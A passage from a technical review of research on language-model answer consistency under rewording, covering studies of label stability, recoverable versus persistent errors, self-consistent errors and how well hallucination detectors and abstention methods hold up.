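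The table shows the share of questions whose label changed, followed by the share of sets with conflicting labels.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% / 29.7% | 9.1% / 21.0% | 3.1% / 15.1% | 4.9% / 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% / 33.8% | 16.4% / 28.3% | 2.9% / 16.4% | 9.7% / 11.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0% / 35.5% | 13.7% / 25.8% | 4.1% / 16.5% | 6.2% / 12.3% |
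| Llama 3 8B | 15.7% / 32.9% | 17.2% / 36.4% | 13.7% / 34.0% | 12.1% / 24.3% |

None of the 13 is a current frontier model, so the exact rates are out of date. For the stronger models in the table, answers to factual questions changed more often than answers to mathematics problems.

Wording sensitivity doesn't explain all of these changes. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across rewordings was 3 to 6 points below its accuracy on the original questions. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points, and the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 4.4. If the models were reacting to phrasing, the weaker one should have lost much more, so a few rewordings that damaged the question probably explain a good part of the drop. Majority voting, which outvotes a few bad rewordings, recovered most of the loss. The study also didn't include repeated runs of the identical question. Commercial models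 occasionally answer an identical prompt differently even under greedy decoding, so some label changes may have had nothing to do with the wording.

### Right at least once and right every time

Faghih and colleagues set an upper and a lower limit on ordinary accuracy. The upper limit, *right at least once*, is the share of questions the model answered correctly under at least one wording, and the lower limit, *right every time*, is the share it answered correctly under every wording.

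| Model | SimpleQA: every time | Original | At least once | TruthfulQA: every time | Original | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 29.8% | 52.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.6% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 44.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 13.1% | 28.8% | 51.0% |

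These are close to the loose and strict senses of "knows". GPT-4.1 knows about half of the SimpleQA answers in the loose sense and a quarter in the strict one. Faghih and colleagues call the loose figure latent knowledge, though one correct answer among many may not prove knowledge.

Both limits depend on how many wordings the researcher tries. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly under each wording, independently, it will be right under all nine of nine wordings on only 39% of questions. A model with a 10% chance per wording, also independent, will be right at least once on 61%. Adding wordings lowers the first figure and raises the second even though the models haven't changed, so comparisons between studies that use different numbers of rewordings are of little use.

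The Bayes' rule calculation assumed that a model's answers disagree on 25% of the questions it knows. We can estimate the real rate from the "right every time" scores if we count a correct answer to the original wording as knowing. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA right in the original wording and 25.0% right every time, so about 35% of its correct answers failed under some rewording. On TruthfulQA the figure is 23%. For GPT-4o, the figures are 62% on SimpleQA and 29% on TruthfulQA. A rule that flagged every disagreement would therefore raise many false alarms.

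The other rate the calculation needs is how often labels conflict when the original answer was not correct. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA this was 42%, compared with 34% when it was correct. Seeing a conflict would then raise the chance that the original answer was not correct only from 62% to 67%. For GPT-4o the relation is reversed, with conflicts on 60% of the questions it got right and 41% of the others. (These rates are rough. For GPT-4.1 they imply an overall conflict rate of 39%, but the paper gives 29.7% elsewhere and doesn't explain the difference.)

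This result comes largely from how the study labels answers, so it counts less against the rewording check than it seems to.

### Different wrong answers with the same label

As in the bridge example, different wrong answers all get the label "incorrect", so comparing labels misses the disagreement between them. Comparing labels does catch disagreement between a correct answer and a wrong one, because their labels differ. The labels therefore undercount disagreement only on questions where the model gave several different wrong answers, and a detector of ignorance should find the most disagreement on those questions.

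The mathematics results show how large the undercount can be, because there Faghih and colleagues also compared the numbers themselves. They calculated the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a problem give different results:

| Model and benchmark | Comparing right or wrong | Comparing the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH-500 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
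| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

For GPT-4.1, which makes few mistakes, the two counts are nearly the same. For Llama 3 8B, which got only 30% of MATH-500 right, comparing answers reveals four times as much disagreement as comparing verdicts. A rewording detector would detect this disagreement because it compares answers. The paper doesn't report this count for the factual sets, where it would be more useful, since wrong answers to mathematics problems often come from calculation errors rather than missing facts.

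### Model size and written reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen 3 models, each with and without long written reasoning before the answer, to separate the effects of size and reasoning. The table gives the share of questions whose label changed, first for direct answers and then for answers with reasoning.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% |
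| 1.7 billion | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% |

Larger models were generally more stable. The smallest model looked stable on SimpleQA only because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B declined 97% and changed label on 1.8%, the lowest rate of any model on that benchmark, but it answered almost nothing correctly.

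Averaged over the four benchmarks, reasoning improved both accuracy and stability. On SimpleQA, however, it made the labels less stable at four of the six model sizes and barely changed accuracy, which for the largest model was 3.8% with reasoning and 4.2% without. Reasoning step by step can correct arithmetic mistakes but can't supply a name the model never stored.

What reasoning did change on SimpleQA was how often the models declined. The 14-billion-parameter model went from declining 25% of the original questions to 60%, and the 1.7-billion one went from 62% to 21%. At five of the six sizes, labels became less stable when the rate of declining moved closer to one half and more stable when it moved away. That is what one would expect if most of the changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. (The reasoning runs also have fewer graded questions, so the two columns don't cover quite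 the same set.)

### A model that always picks the same option

Faghih and colleagues used free-form answers. For multiple choice, the largest count comes from Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings for each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, then gave all six versions to 34 models, keeping the answer options and their order the same. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70 to 85% of questions, and two or more different answers for the other 15 to 30%. They gave three different answers for about 2 to 5% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

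Rewording usually lowered accuracy. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on random mixtures of the wordings. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Some of the disagreement may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Lunardi and colleagues didn't check the rewordings by hand. They argue that the meaning was preserved because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added rewordings, whichever end of the list they started from. But bad rewordings spread evenly through the list would produce the same steady rise.

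Their most useful result is that the link between consistency and accuracy reverses with model size. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat the same answer because they barely understand the question, but add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are wrong most often.

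The paper's accuracy table suggests a simpler explanation. Four models from three families, including one with 560 million parameters and one with 7 billion, have identical scores on all six benchmarks (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%). Two more differ from them by a single point on one benchmark. Real attempts at thousands of questions would not produce such a match. These models almost certainly gave the same option number every time, which is right about a quarter of the time when there are four options. Because the order of the options never changed, they were scored as perfectly consistent.

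A rewording check on multiple-choice questions would therefore fail to flag the models in the study that know the least. Shuffling the answer options, as Zhao, Yan and colleagues did for their multiple-choice sets, would identify them.

Lunardi and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning, sampling five chains per question and taking the majority answer. Many models couldn't do this reliably. Among those that could, accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency across rewordings fell by about 7%. On most benchmarks, though, reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent, so the effect probably depends on whether a model's training prepared it to reason at length.

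### The same training content in different words

In all of these experiments, the researchers can't be sure what the models know, so an unstable answer could reflect a half-learned fact. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tried to remove this uncertainty by training their own models. One was an English model with a billion parameters, trained on ordinary web text. They trained a second on the same kind of text after a program translated it into Spanish and back into English. The phrasing differs, but the facts should be nearly the same, although translating twice must lose a few.

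They then gave both models standard multiple-choice tests. A program calculated the probability that each model assigned to the text of each option and took the most probable option as the model's answer, rather than having the model choose a letter. On ARC-Easy, the ordinary model scored 72.3% and the back-translated one 70.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they scored 44.5% and 40.1%.

To find out whether phrasing caused the gap, Janeiro and colleagues used a method they call ParaEval. They wrote up to five alternative wordings of every option, right and wrong, and scored each option by its most probable wording. The scores became 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC-Easy, and 41.5% and 42.7% on HellaSwag, where the back-translated model was now slightly ahead. The scores of paired English and Spanish models at three sizes also moved closer together. At least some of the original gap therefore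 came from the benchmark's wording of the options. For example, the models gave a higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", although both describe the same way of identifying a mineral.

This experiment rewords the answers but not the questions, so it doesn't measure how often a rewording check would go wrong. Unlike the other studies, however, it shows a difference in behaviour between models that had the chance to learn the same things.

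The researchers draw too strong a conclusion from one of their results. When they used the best wording for only the correct option, accuracy rose by at least 5 points. They conclude that many of the original errors were mismatches of phrasing and that the models had the knowledge all along. But using the best wording for only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 12%, and when every option got its best wording, the ordinary English model's score fell slightly. Most of the apparent gain came from giving the correct option more chances to win than the wrong options had. "Right at least once" has a similar weakness, because it gives a model many chances to be right and doesn't count how often it was wrong.

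### How much of the change is plain repetition?

A model that samples its answers will sometimes change them even when the question stays the same. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) measured both this variation and the changes caused by rewording, using the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard from March 2023. They collected 122 common misconceptions about computer security and privacy, such as the belief that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. They asked both chatbots whether each one was true and sorted the replies by whether they supported the claim, rejected it, partly supported it, avoided taking a stance or were off topic.

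When asked once, the two chatbots wrongly supported 21.3% of the misconceptions on average. Chen and colleagues then asked each question four more times in the same words and separately tested four rewordings of each claim.

| | ChatGPT | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error rate from repeating the question | 10.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Further rise from rewording it | 6.6 points | 9.0 points |

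Asking a question again can't make a model less knowledgeable, so these error rates presumably count a misconception if any reply supported it. If so, repetition alone accounts for about 60% of the total increase in ChatGPT's error rate and 30% of the increase in Bard's. Rewording revealed further errors in both chatbots and accounts for most of Bard's increase.

Across the rewordings, the chatbots took at least two stances on an average of 44.7% of the misconceptions. The comparison with repetition shows that phrasing does not account for all of this variation. These systems are long obsolete and the sample is small, but the design is good because it includes a control group in which the wording stays the same, which any experiment on rewording needs.

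### Deciding whether a model knows

A system that acts on ignorance doesn't use the answers directly. It uses a verdict, such as "the model doesn't know this, so withhold the answer". Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested whether such verdicts survive small changes to the prompt. (They are a different group from the one that built the rewording detector.)

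They compared six methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, using 1,000 test questions from each and six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each method either accepts a question, meaning that the model knows the answer, or rejects it. They then made four changes to the prompt:

- adding extra spaces
- adding a typing error to one word of the question
- shuffling the answer options
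- putting one very easy solved question in front, such as 2 + 2

These are not rewordings in the ordinary sense, but they should not change what the model knows, so a good method should give the same verdicts before and after.

#### Measuring overlap

Suppose a method rejects 50 of 1,000 questions before a change and 50 after it, and 20 of the questions are the same. Altogether it has rejected 80 different questions at least once. The overlap of rejections is the number rejected both times divided by the number rejected at least once:

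|R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂| = 20 / 80 = 0.25

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sets of rejected questions before and after the change. The method accepted 920 questions both times and 980 at least once, so the overlap of acceptances is 920/980, or 0.94. Decision agreement, the share of all questions that got the same verdict both times, is (20 + 920)/1,000, also 0.94.

So the same method looks excellent or poor depending on the measure. Chance explains most of the high decision agreement. If the method had picked its 50 rejections at random each time, about 2.5 would match, and decision agreement would still be 0.905. The overlap of rejections would be only 0.03, so 0.25 is poor but far better than random.

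Zhao, Köksal and colleagues combine the two overlaps with a harmonic mean, which is low if either overlap is low. In the example, this balanced overlap is 0.39.

#### What the small changes did

The table gives the balanced overlap for Mistral-7B on MMLU.

| The method rejects a question if | Spaces | Typing error | Shuffled options | Easy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model's probability for its answer is below a threshold | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
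| the model's stated confidence is below a threshold | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| a classifier trained on its internal activations predicts an error | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| the model calls its own answer false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| the model says that it needs more information | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| the model picks an added "none of the above" option | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

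Even adding extra spaces changed many verdicts. The last method nearly matches the invented example, with a decision agreement of 0.93 but a rejection overlap of 0.25 after the spaces were added.

Some of the low figures have specific causes. In the solved example for the "more information" method, the reply to "Do you need more information?" is "No". The model copied that reply for nearly every question and almost stopped rejecting, which explains the 0.04. This is a weakness of the method, but it is weak evidence of how verdicts respond to phrasing in general.

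Shuffling the options can change the model's answer as well as the verdict, and a different verdict on a different answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Among questions that the probability method accepted both times, Mistral-7B gave the same answer in only 66%. The figures for some other models are implausibly low, probably because the program compared the letters of the options instead of their contents. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, supposedly kept its answer in 19% of cases, less than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The models also answered at a temperature of 0.1, so sampling noise may have added a little to the changes.

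Larger models didn't reliably get steadier verdicts. In the Llama family, the "none of the above" method was most stable with 3 billion parameters and less stable with 70 billion. The probability method did improve somewhat with size.

The usual score for these methods, abstain F1, hides the problem. It combines precision and recall for finding wrong answers. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers, abstain F1 was 0.50 both for the original prompt and on average across the spaces, typing errors and shuffled options. But after shuffling, the balanced overlap was only 0.46, so many of the rejected questions had changed. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA also stayed steady while the questions it answered correctly changed.

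#### How two methods can agree on 7% of questions

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues also compared the methods with each other, using the same model and the same prompt. The lowest decision agreement was 7%, between two methods applied to Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. The stated-confidence method rejected 99.4% of the questions and the "none of the above" method rejected 6.8%. Two methods with those rates can't agree on more than about 7% of questions, however well they rank them, so the low agreement doesn't show that they assess the model's knowledge in opposite ways.

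The stated-confidence method needs a threshold, which the researchers tuned on a separate set of questions to minimize mistakes. Mistral-7B gets more than 60% of HellaSwag questions wrong, so if its stated confidence carries little information, rejecting every answer is close to the best policy. The method's verdicts were right 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the "none of the above" method, which accepted nearly every answer.

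The threshold also explains much of the instability within that method. Tuned values ranged from 0.01 to 0.98, and when the researchers replaced extreme values with 0.5, the balanced overlap after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48. Changing the prompt may therefore change a model's stated confidence only slightly, yet flip the verdict because the threshold has moved. The 7% figure is good evidence that people shouldn't treat any one method's yes-or-no verdict as a fact about the model, but weak evidence that the underlying scores contradict each other.

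#### The remedy that the study leaves out

Each of the six methods bases its verdict on a single version of the question, sometimes with a follow-up. The study therefore doesn't test whether a check that pools answers over several rewordings would give steadier verdicts, and its results aren't evidence against such a check.

There is some reason to expect that pooling rewordings makes the verdict depend less on the user's phrasing. When a user rephrases a question, a method that looks at one prompt gets entirely new input, while a method that pools ten rewordings will probably still draw on many of the same kinds of phrasing. Researchers could test this by running the whole check, including writing new rewordings, on each of two equivalent questions and comparing the verdicts.

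Pooling would still leave some noise. Suppose a check flags a question when fewer than seven of ten rewordings produce the model's usual answer. If 95% of all possible rewordings produce that answer, the check will almost never flag the question. If 70% do, it will flag the question in 35% of runs, and two runs with fresh rewordings will give different verdicts 46% of the time. How often the verdicts change would depend mostly on how many real questions fall near the threshold.

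## Rewording wrong answers many times: missing knowledge or failed retrieval

When a model gives a wrong answer and its answers to other wordings disagree, either it never stored the fact or it stored it but failed to produce it under the user's phrasing. A researcher with an answer key can try to tell which happened by asking the question in many more ways and looking for a correct answer. Kim and colleagues did this for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

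### Three kinds of wrong answer

The researchers generated 30 rewordings of each question. They also used three versions of the accompanying instruction, all asking for the bare answer, and five decoding settings, one greedy and four with sampling. All combinations together come to 450 tries per question. If the model got the original question wrong, the other tries decided its label:

- A *recoverable error* got a correct answer on at least one try. Kim and colleagues call this a "semantic illusion".
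- *Expressed uncertainty* means that no try was correct, but the model said at least once that it didn't know or wasn't sure.
- A *persistent error* got a wrong answer on every try, with no such admission. Kim and colleagues call this a "confabulation".

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark.

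"Confabulation" is the more confusing name, because Farquhar and colleagues use it for unstable errors. Their finding that semantic entropy detects these errors therefore doesn't conflict with a finding that detectors struggle with what Kim and colleagues call confabulations.

The table shows how the wrong answers divided with ten rewordings per question. For the second row, the researchers gave the model a fourth instruction, which was to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

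| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask for the bare answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one inviting "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Nearly all the persistent errors moved to the "expressed uncertainty" category once the model was allowed to decline. The size of this shift is misleading, because a single "I don't know" in up to 200 tries is enough to change the label. The model may have named the same wrong person in the other 199. The small rise in recoverable errors probably has a similar cause, since the extra instruction gave the model 50 more chances to be right.

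More rewordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the persistent share as an upper limit on what the model can't access. Part of the stability they found at about ten rewordings is automatic, because they compared each set of ten with the full pool of 30 it came from. Ten rewordings can also miss many recoverable errors. If 4 of the 30 rewordings bring out the right answer, a random ten will include none of them 18% of the time.

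### Disagreement as a sign of knowledge

Taken at face value, these results nearly reverse the conclusion drawn from the rewording check, that disagreement suggests the model doesn't know the answer. The answers to a recoverable error disagree by definition, because the original is wrong and at least one other is right, while the answers to a persistent error may or may not disagree. So if a check used the same tries and flagged any disagreement, then for at least 62% of the wrong answers it flagged, the model would also have given the right answer. If one correct answer is enough to count as knowing, disagreement on a wrong answer would indicate knowledge more often than ignorance.

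A model that lacks a fact needs documents or further training, while one that has the fact but retrieves it unreliably might only need a different prompt. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge. Most of those papers (11% of all 91) had never tested whether the errors disappeared under another phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. Kim and colleagues recommend testing this first.

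A user may still be unable to correct a recoverable error. For the median recoverable question, only 17% of the rewordings produced a correct answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. The most common answer would usually be wrong, unless the wrong answers were very scattered. Without an answer key, a user can't tell which rewordings produced the correct answer.

### Four patterns of answers

The three labels leave out whether the wrong answers agree with each other, which is what a disagreement score measures. Combining the two gives four cases:

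| Answers across rewordings | What a disagreement score does | Likely state of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Lets the answer through, correctly | It has the fact, or at least a memorised reply |
| Stable and wrong | Lets the answer through and misses the error | It learned something false, or favours one wrong candidate under every wording |
| Varying and sometimes right | Flags the question, whether or not the user's own answer was right | It retrieves the fact unreliably, or it is guessing |
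| Varying and never right | Flags the question, correctly | It probably lacks the fact in usable form |

The label "persistent error" covers both wrong answers that stay the same when the question is reworded and wrong answers that change. A disagreement score detects only the ones that change.

The score also can't distinguish unreliable retrieval from missing knowledge. In the earlier bridge example, the model's ten answers were 1931, 1913 or 1937. The model was sometimes right if the bridge opened in 1913 and never right if it opened in 1925, but the answers and the entropy are the same in both cases. We can distinguish the two cases only by checking the answers against the correct date.

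Very high entropy scores may indicate missing knowledge more often than moderate scores do. If a model gives the right answer twice in ten tries and the same wrong answer the other eight times, the entropy is 0.50. Ten different wrong answers give 2.30. Testing for this tendency would require the scores and the labels for the same questions.

Wu and colleagues sort benchmark questions into a similar grid by accuracy and by C3, their measure of how little the answers change when a neutral sentence comes before the question. They call high-accuracy questions "mastered" if the answers are stable and "brittle" if they aren't, and low-accuracy questions "biased" if the answers are stable and "unlearned" if they aren't. Most CommonsenseQA questions were mastered. The programming benchmark HumanEval had many mastered questions but also a long tail of brittle ones. The statistics exam had a sizeable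 cluster of biased questions, and most SimpleQA questions were unlearned.

Both measures in this grid are averages over 16 models, so the grid describes questions rather than any one model. If half the models reliably know an answer and the other half reliably get it wrong, the average accuracy is 50%, which is not the accuracy of any of them. The dividing lines are the medians over all six benchmarks, so about half of the questions count as high on each axis however good the models are. Wu and colleagues suggest that brittle questions may have leaked into training data, so that models match their surface form without understanding them, but a fact that many models have only partly learned would produce the same pattern.

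The grid does have one advantage over the recoverable and persistent labels. It separates unstable questions by how often the models were right, instead of whether they were ever right, so a single lucky answer has little effect.

### How much one correct answer proves

If a model has probability p of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it is right at least once in k tries is

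P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that guesses at random among four options has p = 0.25. In ten tries it will be right at least once 94% of the time, and its wrong answers will nearly all count as recoverable. Even a very poor guesser does well if it has enough tries:

| Chance of being right per try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
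| 2% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

The last column is relevant because ten rewordings, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 tries. The tries aren't independent, since the same wording will mostly produce the same answer under greedy decoding and at a low temperature. The effective number is therefore lower than 150, though probably higher than ten.

A model can often narrow the possibilities without knowing the answer, even when the questions are open, as they were in Kim and colleagues' study. It may know that the answer must be a planet, a member of the Beatles or a French river. A model that chose at random among six plausible candidates would be right about 17% of the time, which is the median for Gemma's recoverable errors.

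The same problem came up in research on mathematical reasoning, where "right at least once in k tries" is called Pass@k. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) studied a set of probability problems whose test answers had only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries, a 7-billion-parameter model solved every problem at least once. The researchers argue that a score like this does not separate ability from chance, because any model with a non-zero probability of being right will eventually reach 100%.

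Their alternative, Cover@τ, counts a problem as solved only if the share of correct tries is at least τ. Suppose model A is right half the time on every problem, and model B is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With enough tries, A's Pass@k approaches 100% while B's stays at 50%. With τ set to 0.8, however, A's Cover@τ is 0% and B's is still 50%.

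On a harder version of the probability problems, the 7-billion-parameter model beat versions of itself that had received extra training in reasoning, as long as τ was below 0.01. Its score dropped sharply when τ rose to 0.025, because it solved most of the problems it had seemed able to solve less than once in forty tries.

For reworded questions too, the share of errors that count as recoverable depends on the cutoff. Requiring a correct answer at least once is arbitrary, as is requiring one on at least 20% of rewordings. But with the 20% cutoff, more than half of the recoverable errors in both Llama and Gemma would no longer count, and the recoverable share would fall from 62% to roughly 30% or less.

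### Whether the researchers' checks rule out luck

Kim and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that recoverable errors reflect knowledge the model can access. None of them includes a guessing baseline.

Their numerical test for hints, described earlier, is good evidence that the rewordings didn't give the answer away. It doesn't rule out guessing, because a model can occasionally guess right without a hint. They add that only recoverable questions got a correct answer, but that follows from the definition of recoverable.

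The labels were also fairly stable when the decoding settings changed. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though it produced exactly the same text only 34% of the time. But random guessing can also produce stable labels. Ten guesses at a four-option question would earn the label "recoverable" 94% of the time, so two sets of ten guesses would get the same label 89% of the time.

To check whether luck explains the recovered answers, the researchers could choose in advance a wrong answer of the same kind for each question, such as another French river, and count how often the model gives it in response to the rewordings. If the model gave the correct answer much more often than this decoy, luck would be a poor explanation. The decoy would have to be about as well known as the correct answer, because models tend to guess famous names.

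#### A stricter test of knowledge

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues set a much higher bar. They asked each question six times in the same words, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling, and counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six replies were correct. If none was correct, they counted the knowledge as missing, and they set aside everything in between. A guesser with four options would pass this test once in 4,096 questions if its guesses were independent. (They may not be. A model that settles on one candidate and repeats it six times passes whenever that candidate happens to be right.)

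On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was right all six times on 66.0% of questions, never right on 30.6% and sometimes right on only 3.4%. At most 10% of the questions it got wrong under greedy decoding were therefore right on another try, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 62% of wrong answers were recoverable. Some of the difference comes from the questions and prompts, but much of it probably comes from the number and variety of tries. The share of errors counted as failed retrieval depends heavily on how thoroughly the researcher searches for a correct answer.

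Failed retrieval does happen, though, even by the strict test. Simhi and colleagues changed the text around questions that the models had answered correctly six times out of six, but left the questions themselves the same. The models then got 4 to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7 to 14% on Natural Questions. Sometimes the added text was only a request to be accurate. With one such request added, Llama's answer for the national animal of Greenland changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral-7B's answer for the location of the Java Trench changed from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

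The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors, but the model would still have the knowledge. The steering experiment at the start of the report also supports the classification, since steering helped mainly with these errors.

### Detecting and correcting each kind of error

If recoverable and persistent errors have different causes, different methods should work on them. Kim and colleagues tested this with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The table gives averages for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors that a method replaced with the right answer.

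| | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, labels from the bare instructions | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, labels that include the invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, labels from the bare instructions | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Corrected, labels that include the invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With the bare instructions, these detectors missed about a third of both recoverable and persistent errors. The small difference between the two miss rates is not meaningful, because the rates of individual methods had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

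The figure rose from 34.2% to 50.4% because inviting the model to say "I don't know" changed which errors counted as persistent. The invitation didn't make persistent errors harder to detect, since the detectors' input never included it. Only 4% of wrong answers still counted as persistent, and these were the ones where the model never hedged despite having permission. Detectors that look for uncertainty would probably do badly on those answers.

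The results for correction are much clearer. Correction methods fixed about 30% of recoverable errors and 2 to 4% of persistent ones. Kim and colleagues argue that this supports their distinction, because methods that never used the rewordings still worked better on the errors that rewording could fix. This is their best evidence that the labels predict something useful, but it doesn't show why they do. A correction method often gives the model another chance to answer. If the model is right on one try in six, another try will sometimes succeed, whether the model retrieves the fact unreliably or guesses among six names. If it was wrong on every earlier try, another attempt will rarely help.

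Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, far more than any other type of method, but they corrected recoverable errors even more often. If persistent errors came only from missing facts, outside information should have helped most with those. Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods often failed to supply the particular fact that was missing. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because neither rewording nor added documents will lead a model to a wrong answer listed as correct. The result also weakens the case for trying other wordings before outside information, since outside information helped with both kinds of error.

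### Confidently wrong answers

Any check based on disagreement misses wrong answers that stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, identified these errors by asking a model each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times with sampling. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they called it a self-consistent error.

They then tested how well existing methods separated such errors from correct answers in four open models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are largely due to how the researchers chose the self-consistent errors. The sampled answers for each error all agreed, so its entropy was as low as it could be. Some correct answers varied between samples, which made them look less reliable than the errors and pushed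 some scores below 0.5.

The results for other methods are more informative because the selection didn't directly determine them. On self-consistent errors, the probability that a model gave to its own answer scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and asking the model to judge its answer scored between 0.53 and 0.75. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations did best, at 0.75 to 0.86, but like the other methods, it did worse on these errors than on varying ones.

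Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, varying errors became much less common as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Disagreement between answers to the same wording therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models. Rewording the question might change some of these stable answers, but this experiment didn't include it.

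A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen 2.5 14B made one, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained an additional classifier on another model's activations as it read the answer. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent SciQ errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

A model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has the relevant fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) again started with questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then added one of two introductions before the questions. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other, which includes deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students who only need to pass a test. The researchers kept the questions that the model now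 got wrong and measured its certainty using the probability of the first word of its answer, the gap between the two most probable first words, and semantic entropy.

For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the overlap between the confident errors under the two introductions was 27%, compared with less than 4% for random selections of errors of the same size, so these errors weren't just random slips. When the researchers withheld uncertain answers, the most errors got through when they measured uncertainty by how much sampled answers differed.

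A model can have a fact stored and still give the same wrong answer each time it is asked in a particular context. Whether a rewording check would catch this probably depends on which part of the prompt it changes. If it rewords the question but keeps the child's introduction, the cause of the error remains and the answers may all agree. Removing the introduction would be more likely to produce the correct answer, which would conflict with the earlier wrong ones.

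### Testing stable answers with related questions

Even a stable correct answer, the safest-looking of the four cases, may be an isolated association between a question and a name. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when several other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

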